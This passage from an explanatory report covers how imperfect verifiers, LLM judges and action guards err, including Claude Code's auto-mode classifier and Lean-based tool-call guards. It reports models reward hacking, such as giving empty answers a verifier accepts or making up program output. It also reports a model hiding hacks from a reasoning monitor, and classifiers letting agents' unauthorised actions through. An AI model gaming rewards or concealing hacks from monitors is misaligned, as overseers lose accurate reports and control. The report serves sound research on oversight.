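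| 5 | 5 | 125 labels |
| 0 | 10 | 180 labels |

In the first row, the judge accepts everything, so its verdicts provide no information even though they agree with the truth 90% of the time. In the last row, the judge catches every wrong output, but half of the 20 outputs it rejects are correct.

Dorner and colleagues found that the factor usually stayed well below two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It exceeded two only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. More selective sampling could also improve on the limit, but in their tests it rarely did so by much.

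The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reliable reference answer. Suppose such a judge misjudges 2% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If the evaluated model is right 60% of the time, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts can be worth up to about 1,200 human labels alone. If a later model is right 99% of the time, the same judge makes more mistakes than the model, and the 100 labels are worth at most about 147.

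## What happens when the checked model is trained against the check?

When a developer uses a check's verdicts as rewards, the model learns to produce more of whatever the check accepts, including any wrong answers. An error rate measured before training may therefore no longer hold after it.

### How J scales the learning signal

The usual training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for its group and makes above-average responses more likely. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

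Suppose the check's chance of error depends only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − r, where r is the false-rejection rate, and a wrong one earns a, the false-acceptance rate. If a share p of responses is correct, the average reward is a + J × p, where J = 1 − r − a. This is the same formula as for a judge's observed acceptance rate.

Subtracting this average leaves

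correct response: (1 − r) − (a + J × p) = J(1 − p)

wrong response: a − (a + J × p) = −J × p

With a perfect check, the training signal would be 1 − p for right answers and −p for wrong ones. Random errors multiply both signals by J. With a = 0.2, r = 0.3 and p = 0.4, J is 0.5, so the signals shrink from +0.6 and −0.4 to +0.3 and −0.2. Their signs don't change, so the model should learn the same thing more slowly. If J is 0, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

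Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling is exact only for algorithms that subtract the average. Many also divide by the standard deviation, which adds another factor. They cite experiments on code generation that compared two checks with J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when trained with the check whose errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 with the one whose errors were mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the check made no errors. J therefore doesn't fully determine the result, even when errors are random.

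### Errors that a model can repeat

A model trained against a check can learn to produce or avoid the property that triggers the check's systematic errors, but it can't learn to influence random ones.

Suppose a check accepts 5% of wrong refund reports. If these errors are random, the rate stays at 5% throughout training. But if the check accepts every report that contains a particular phrase, and 5% of wrong reports contain it, the model can learn to use the phrase every time. The false-acceptance rate then approaches 100% and J approaches 0.

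### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one chosen error at a time and still track the model's true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

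| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect check | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a harmless keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
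| Accepts any response with a keyword linked to writing code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors in the check delay learning but hardly affect final performance. This conclusion fits Qwen better than OLMo, which finished 13.5 points lower when the check rejected half of its correct answers. All the runs stopped after 500 steps, so longer training might have closed that gap.

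Systematic false acceptances harmed training more. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, and a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50 the check was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all responses in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

A tolerance of 10% is much looser than the one part in ten thousand in Xin's audit. But Egashira and colleagues also trained a model that could already follow instructions and often came close to the right answer. Training that model stalled at a tolerance of one part in ten thousand and reduced its accuracy at every larger tolerance they tried.

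The two keywords led to different results because they encouraged different behaviour. With the harmless keyword, the model added the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With the other, it wrote a short program and made up the program's output. In one example, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues predict which errors are dangerous using a measure they call a property's conditional advantage. They score each response with the perfect check, compare that score with its group's scores in the usual way, and average the results over the responses that have the property. In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. A phrase that appears in both correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. The researchers tried about 60 short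 phrases, each in a separate training run.

| Conditional advantage | Phrase common before training | Phrase rare before training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Learning stalls | The phrase can spread, and learning then stalls |
| Negative | Accuracy collapses | The phrase becomes rarer and does little harm |

A check's initial error rate can't be used to predict which of these outcomes will occur, and the check with fewer initial errors can even produce the less accurate model. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the tolerance one-sided, so that the check accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start and therefore had a higher J than the two-sided check, but the models trained against it ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

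Using a perfect check on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a stall, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

The main results held across three random seeds and on a model with 32 billion parameters. But the task was simple arithmetic, and the researchers chose the errors. A real check may contain several errors, or none that the model can find.

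### Better in tests, worse as a reward

Huang and colleagues tested real checks by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with Math-Verify's rules as the first check. In some runs, a small language model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected.

They also fine-tuned that small model for the job, which raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted. But the fine-tuned version worked less well as a reward than the original.

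| Check used in training | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned version of that model | 55.6 |

These scores come from the best point in each run, so they leave out what happened later. At regular intervals, GPT-4o regraded 1,000 of the model's responses. After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. The model had learned to give nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task.

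Huang and colleagues then gave various verifiers 13 types of deliberately worthless answers. One type fooled their fine-tuned verifier 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. The ordinary model was also easy to fool, although the training run had not exposed this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was not capable enough to discover how. A successful run with one model therefore doesn't show that the same check is safe to use with a stronger one.

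The xVerify models resisted the attacks far better. None of the six types of attack that Huang and colleagues report in most detail fooled either version more than 1.1% of the time. The xVerify models are discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly, while generative verifiers first write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning towards the wrong verdict. They also think that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant text.

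In a training run with the larger xVerify model, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and the accuracy of the model being trained did not collapse. Static accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because another trained verifier, which writes out its reasoning, had the same average precision as this xVerify model and higher recall, yet some attacks fooled it more than 20% of the time. A robust verifier can still reject many correct answers, as a related xVerify model did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

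Developers can also train a judge on the worthless answers it has accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 per run. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### False rejections change habits

False rejections also shape what a model learns. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a check that rejected one common format did almost no lasting harm because the models switched to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case with Math-Verify, where a model learned to put its answers in a LaTeX box.

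Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with a check that rejected every answer in English. At first, the check rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic.

Learning a format is useful if another program has to read the output. But a model trained against a check can also learn habits that nobody intended. If a developer used the MGSM scoring program as a reward, a model that wrote two thousand as "2.000" in French would learn to drop the separator, even if French readers preferred to have it.

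A model can't always avoid a false rejection by changing its style. If a parser fails on every set, as the cascade in Xin's audit did, correct answers to questions about sets earn no reward, and the model gets no useful signal from those questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In the same study, repairing such errors during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

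### Checks that get worse during training

A check can also lose accuracy because the model's remaining mistakes become harder to recognize. One example is the verifier that missed most of a stronger model's wrong answers, although that comparison did not involve training.

Gupta and Joshi cite two studies that followed a check during training. The first study rewarded responses that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. In one run, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In the second, a weak judge graded medical answers against a rubric. At first, the judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met, and this share later rose to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

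Neither case involved a reference answer. For checks that use one, Gupta and Joshi treat the loss of accuracy as a hypothesis not yet tested directly. Huang and colleagues found that rules reject more correct answers from stronger models, but they compared different models rather than following one through training.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search this text for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

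| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Suppose the number of hacks rose in step with the features of the solutions, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the 61% drop in related terms came largely from the model writing less about the hacks it still mentioned.

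The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Similarly, if a shop penalized its refund agent for writing "I skipped the identity check", the agent could learn to leave out the sentence and still skip the check.

A monitor that flags every mention of a hack falsely accepts hacks that the model doesn't mention. In this run, its false-acceptance rate would have risen from 11.2% to 36.4%, so J would have fallen from at most 0.89 to at most 0.64. A monitor that inspected the solutions themselves would not have had this weakness, although a model might learn to disguise its solutions too.

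In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The harm may depend on how strongly training optimizes against the monitor. *CoT Monitoring*, earlier research from OpenAI, found that including such a monitor in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimization. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, although it relies on imperfect indirect measures.

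### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Some researchers have concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, while others have concluded that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two groups studied different kinds of errors.

The reassuring results come mostly from experiments with random errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, chosen at random. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the theory predicts slow learning in the right direction. When 50% of rewards were reversed, J was 0 and the model learned nothing.

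Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The loss grew from 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. A reversed reward favours many different wrong answers, which probably teach the model nothing consistent, whereas a reference that contains the model's own mistake rewards that mistake whenever the model repeats it. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction designed for random errors failed here, even when given the true error rate.

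Neither claim covers the most dangerous case, a false acceptance that the model can trigger on any question. A keyword triggered such an error and reduced Qwen's accuracy to 0.6%. But a systematic false acceptance is harmless if the model can't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and the false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

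A check with random errors is therefore generally "good enough" when J is well above zero, but not always. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study with a fixed training budget in which random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

Some of the apparent tolerance may also come from what a model learned before this training. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the test problems were already in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause.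 This uncertainty affects much of the evidence, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on agents' actions.

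## How do strict and interpretive checks work on agent actions and written policies?

A check on an agent's actions has to decide before the agent sends a payment or deletes a file, whereas a wrong verdict on a graded answer can be corrected later. A false acceptance can do lasting damage, while a false rejection forces the agent to retry, replace or abandon the action. Most of these checks apply fixed rules first and use a language model when the verdict depends on what a user or a policy's author meant.

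### Permitted and forbidden lists

The simplest check compares each action with a list and either blocks only the listed actions or allows only those. Normalization, which converts different ways of writing an action to one standard form, lets more actions match the list. A list of forbidden actions therefore blocks more, while a list of permitted actions allows more.

Suppose an agent emails refund details to staff, and a list contains the address j.smith@shop.example. The company's mail system ignores capital letters but not dots, so "J.Smith" reaches the same person, while "jsmith" reaches a colleague. A broad matching rule lowercases names and deletes their dots before comparing them.

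| List and matching | Agent writes to J.Smith (same person) | Agent writes to jsmith (colleague) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, exact | Allows: false acceptance | Allows: correct |
| Forbidden, broad | Blocks: correct | Blocks: false rejection |
| Permitted, exact | Blocks: false rejection | Blocks: correct |
| Permitted, broad | Allows: correct | Allows: false acceptance |

Broad matching makes a forbidden list safer because it blocks more addresses, but it makes a permitted list less safe because it allows more. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances should therefore match forbidden entries broadly and permitted entries exactly. An embedding check that approves any instruction close enough to an approved one works like a permitted list with very broad matching, and the drift guard that Frias audited approved every reversal.

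Users of Claude Code often write permitted lists that are broader than they look. For example, a rule can allow every shell command that begins with "python", but a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that permits some shell commands. The figure was 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules like the Python one. In auto mode, Claude Code sets these broad rules aside. This requires a list of overly broad rules, which is itself a forbidden list, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

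The designer also has to decide what happens to actions that nobody thought to list. Security engineers have recommended since the 1960s that a system refuse access unless a rule grants it, a principle called fail-safe defaults. Designers of any large system will overlook something. If they leave an action off a permitted list, the agent can't do its work and somebody soon complains, but an action missing from a forbidden list succeeds, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

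### Well-formed and permitted calls

Agents usually act through tool calls, which are structured requests with a tool's name and its arguments. A schema states which arguments a tool takes and the type of each. A refund tool's schema might require an order number, a whole number of cents and one of four reasons. The tool would reject both "$1,200.00" and "about twelve hundred", so the agent has to enter the amount as 120000 before any check compares it with a rule.

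A perfectly formed call can still refund the wrong customer. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guard that checks both things against a policy written in Lean. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one permit covers the action.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No prohibition applies.
- Every relevant rule runs without an error.

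The last condition matters when data are missing. If an order has no recorded status, this guard blocks the action, whereas a carelessly written program might treat the order as "not cancelled" and allow it. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the customer confirmed this exact exchange. The guard takes these facts from the database and its own log, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer agreed.

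Sankar and colleagues tested the guard on tau2-bench with five open models. Without it, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With it, they executed none, because the guard is designed to block any call the policy denies. Task success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% with it. When the guard also reported which rule the agent had broken, task success was 70.9%, and the drop from 72.7% was not statistically significant.

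An LLM judge that read the benchmark's written policy flagged violations in 9.7% of the unguarded runs and 5.6% of the guarded ones. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, so some of the flags in the guarded runs may be real violations of the rest, and others may be the judge's mistakes. Two of the Lean rules are also stricter than the written policy. Of the 1,702 blocked calls, 164 broke only those two rules, so about one block in ten was probably a false rejection under the written policy.

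Refusing by default blocks much more ordinary work when nobody has written the permissions. On DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but granted no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but that of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate of ordinary telecom tasks, which required no changes to data, stayed the same.

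### Should a tool accept malformed requests?

A tool could instead guess what a malformed request means and read "$1,200.00" as 120,000 cents. Early internet engineers recommended this sort of tolerance in their robustness principle, under which programs should follow the specification strictly when sending data and tolerate faults when receiving it.

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, argues that this tolerance does harm over time. A developer whose program sends faulty messages notices and fixes the fault if most other programs reject them. If most accept them, the fault survives, other programs come to rely on it, and every new program has to tolerate it too. Two programs may also interpret the same message differently. One refund tool might read "1.200" as twelve hundred dollars and another as one dollar and twenty cents.

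Thomson and Schinazi also describe where tolerance makes sense. Specifications always have gaps, and early on, getting a protocol into use matters more than perfecting it. People who write web pages by hand benefit from browsers that forgive mistakes. Some software can't be updated, so others have to work around its faults. A strict rule can also be so severe that few implementations follow it. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, originally required a router to reset the whole connection after one invalid update. Few implementations did so, and a later standard set out precise, milder responses. They prefer this kind of solution, where the specification lists the variants it accepts and defines how to handle errors. The Board did not approve the document unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in all situations.

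Strict checks suit agents' tool calls well because an agent that receives a clear error message can correct the call and send it again. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, naming the broken rule instead of just refusing the action raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. A tool that reads customers' messages needs to be more tolerant, because a customer typing an amount into a chat is more like someone writing a web page.

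### A permitted list with a classifier behind it

Auto mode's fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading files, commands that the user has narrowly permitted, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A language model, called the classifier, judges everything else.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second examines the same material, reasons step by step and can overrule the first. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on real actions by its employees, on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and on invented attempts to leak data.

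| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 cases) | Real dangerous actions allowed (52 cases) | Invented leaks allowed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false rejections to about a twentieth but roughly triples false acceptances. The Youden index barely changes on the real dangerous actions, from 0.85 to 0.83, and rises from 0.90 to 0.94 on the invented leaks. Because there are only 52 real cases, the full pipeline's actual false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

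In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared code's history. A fixed rule can detect the overwriting command but can't determine what the user meant to authorize.

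The designers also limited what the classifier reads. They removed the agent's messages so that the agent could not argue for its actions, and they removed tool results because these may contain hostile instructions. A version that read only the tool calls missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested, so the final version also reads the user's messages.

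Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on how well people catch dangerous commands themselves. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, though, and people might be more careful with their own files.

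An outside test gave far worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment with 128 constructed scenarios that differed in factors such as how much an action would affect. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 others (19.8%). These rates give a Youden index of about zero.

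The figures for actions that reached the classifier imply that it allowed 64 of the 115. The fixed rules let the other 51 through before they reached the classifier, so a better classifier could not have stopped them. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers built scenarios to probe the limits of permission, while Anthropic collected incidents from real use. The experiment shows how much a classifier's error rate depends on how clearly the user stated what the agent may do.

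Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. The classifier has no discretion once this rule applies, but it still has to recognize that a file contains a secret. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

### How far judges disagree about a written rule

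Many policies are written only in ordinary language. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models apply such rules. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one.

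For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, on equality and on wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%. Because one dissenter out of five counts as disagreement, these figures overstate how often any single judge dissents. If each judge independently dissented 13% of the time, half of the conversations would show a disagreement. To reach 85%, each would have to dissent about a third of the time, which is still a lot for a yes-or-no question.

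He and colleagues then told the judges how to read the five rules with the most disagreement, using 12 strategies adapted from the principles that courts apply to statutes. One strategy keeps to the narrow meaning of the words, and another looks to their broader purpose. For all five rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no strategy. But the benefit depended on the rule. Most strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only one produced a net improvement on the rule about humanity's benefit. Part of the gain may also come from choosing rules that had scored badly without a strategy, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again under other conditions.

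Rewriting the rules appeared to work better. In this experiment, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each response under all 12 strategies. He and colleagues measured disagreement using entropy, which is 0 if all 12 verdicts agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
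| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared these versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty with a prohibition, which can produce agreement by requiring less. For example, a pancake recipe doesn't discourage torture, so judges can disagree about whether it follows the original rule, but they can all accept it under the revised rule because it clearly doesn't promote torture.

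Another method, which rewrote rules to increase agreement between judges, turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand that every response include at least one original song or rhyme that teaches good behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but that has little to do with long-term risks. He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the revised rules.

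It's also unclear whether the revised rules would make different models agree. The equality rule is one of the two that the five models disagreed on most, yet Qwen2.5-32B gave almost the same verdicts on it under every strategy. Telling one model to read a rule in 12 ways evidently misses some of the differences between models, and the rewriting experiment measured only the differences between one model's readings.

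### Translating a policy into logic

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that turns a written policy into formal rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a staff handbook rule that an employee is eligible for parental leave if they are full-time and have worked there for more than 12 months. Suppose an employee writes that they are full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells them they are eligible.

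1. Before any questions arrive, the service extracts rules and variables from the handbook. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, the service follows a method by Bayless and colleagues in which language models do this translation.
2. When the chatbot answers, several language models translate the exchange into values: full-time is true, months of service is 18, and the claim is that eligibility is true.
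3. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, compares these values with the rule.

Only the last step is exact, so a mistake in either translation carries through to the result. The same happens when a pipeline uses Lean to check ordinary answers. The service can return several results.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the facts and rules | Full-time, 18 months: eligible |
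| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Full-time, 18 months: not eligible |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Full-time, 6 months: eligible |
| Impossible | The facts or rules contradict each other | Both full-time and part-time |
| Ambiguous translation | The models translated the text differently | "2 years" becomes 2 or 24 months |

The third example is probably wrong under the handbook, but the service would not mark it as invalid because the rule specifies who is eligible without ruling anyone out. Catching the error would require another rule stating that employees with 12 months or less are not eligible.

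The service handles ambiguity by comparing the models' translations. Its confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing, so if two of three agree, the score is 0.67. If the score falls below a threshold set by the developer, the service gives no verdict on the claim and shows up to two competing readings, which the developer can use to ask the user what they meant. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong translations through but leaves more claims without a verdict. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a translation is right, because the models can share a mistake, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

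A clearer description of a variable can prevent some of these disagreements. AWS advises developers to state that the service length is in months and that two years means 24. A "valid" result covers only what the models translated. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the developer has to look for that warning.

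Such translations are hard to evaluate because ordinary sentences often have several reasonable readings. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for translating requirements into a logic of events over time, removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. When a sentence is ambiguous, a system can lose points for reading it differently from the person who wrote the reference formula.

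A guard doesn't always need the one right formula, however. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, ask only that an enforced rule be sufficient, meaning that everything it allows is also allowed under the original policy. Such a rule can cause false rejections but no false acceptances. One of their examples is the policy that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model might translate it in several ways:

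- The sender must have a certificate and a signed token for payments.
- The sender must have a certificate.
- The sender must have any valid credential, such as a password-like key.

A solver sorts the candidate rules from strict to loose, which is an exact step. A language model then judges one loosening at a time. Moving from the second candidate to the third would admit senders with a key but no certificate, so the model must judge whether such senders count as authenticated in this setting. A forbidden request can get through only if the model wrongly answers yes, because a wrong no stops the search at a rule that is too strict.

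A similar search in the other direction finds the strictest candidates that the policy certainly implies. The difference between the two results is a formula describing the situations that remain undecided, so an engineer can see what to ask the policy's author.

On 20 AWS security policies that experts assessed, this method never chose an unsafe formula, though a sample this small is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. A majority vote among translations chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases. When the same language model judged each whole formula against the policy, it also chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases, and it rejected every candidate in another 30%. For a further 152 policies, Acar and Goldweber inspected only the choices that an LLM judge had flagged and confirmed that three were unsafe.

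## When is a strict check worth its false rejections?

Acar and Goldweber accept some false rejections to avoid false acceptances. Doing so makes sense for a payment service but may not for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often each check makes that error, and how often the agent is right.

### The cost inequality

Let p be the share of an agent's outputs that are correct. If a check has false-rejection rate r and false-acceptance rate a, its errors cost on average, per output,

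p × r × (cost of a false rejection) + (1 − p) × a × (cost of a false acceptance)

A strict check usually has the higher r and a semantic check the higher a. The strict check is cheaper when

(1 − p) × (cost of a false acceptance) × (extra false acceptances of the semantic check) > p × (cost of a false rejection) × (extra false rejections of the strict check)

where the extra errors are differences between the two checks' rates. Suppose the strict check rejects 14% of correct outputs and accepts 0.5% of wrong ones, while the semantic check rejects 6% and accepts 5%. These rates are illustrative, but they are similar in size to some that researchers have measured on mathematical answers. The table applies them to 1,000 refund reports.

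| Share of reports that are correct | Extra correct reports the strict check rejects | Extra wrong reports the semantic check accepts | Strict check is cheaper if a false acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 36 | 0.4 false rejections |
| 50% | 40 | 22.5 | 1.8 false rejections |
| 90% | 72 | 4.5 | 16 false rejections |
| 99% | 79 | 0.45 | 176 false rejections |

If 90% of reports are correct and an employee spends two dollars' worth of time recovering each one that is wrongly rejected, the strict check saves money when a wrong report costs more than 32 dollars. A wrong report that causes a 1,200-dollar refund to be marked as settled probably costs more than that.

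A strict check gets harder to justify as the agent improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs to catch. Rules also tend to reject more correct answers from stronger models, which weakens the case further. But judges without a reference answer tend to miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, which favors the strict check. A team therefore has to measure the error rates of both checks again when it changes the agent.

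The result is also sensitive to the semantic check's false-acceptance rate. If the check accepts five of 100 wrong reports in a test, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 90% of reports correct, the break-even point is then between about 7 and 43 false rejections for each false acceptance.

Choosing the check with the higher Youden index (J) can give a different answer. The semantic check has the higher index here, 0.89 against 0.855. But J gives both error rates equal weight, which is right only if p × (harm from a false rejection) equals (1 − p) × (harm from a false acceptance). At p = 0.9, a false acceptance would have to do nine times as much harm as a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi found conflicting advice for training, with one study recommending precision and another recommending J. No fixed ratio of harms can settle the matter in training, because the harm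 from a false acceptance depends on whether the model can learn to trigger it, as Egashira and colleagues showed.

### What retries change

An agent can often retry after a rejection, so a correct output is lost only if the check rejects every attempt, but a wrong output is accepted if any attempt passes. Assume for simplicity that an agent is either right on all its attempts at a task or wrong on all of them. With three independent attempts, the strict check's false-rejection rate falls from 14% to 0.14³, or about 0.3%, and the semantic check's false-acceptance rate rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

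| | Strict: false rejections | Semantic: false rejections | Strict: false acceptances | Semantic: false acceptances | Break-even cost at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 14% | 6% | 0.5% | 5% | 16 |
| Three independent attempts | 0.3% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 14.3% | 0.2 |
| Three attempts with error correlation 0.53 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 9.4% | 4.7 |

Independent retries would almost always favour the strict check. They remove nearly all its false rejections and leave its false-acceptance rate low.

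The last row is more realistic, because an agent that writes "1200 USD" once will probably write it again. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group written by one small model for one mathematics problem. (GRPO is the training algorithm described earlier.) The checkers' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), so eight answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

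To apply this correlation to retries, suppose that the check gives all three attempts the same verdict on 53% of tasks, and that its errors are independent on the other 47%. The chance that it rejects a correct output three times is then 0.53 × 0.14 + 0.47 × 0.14³, or 7.5%, so retries remove about half of the false rejections instead of nearly all.

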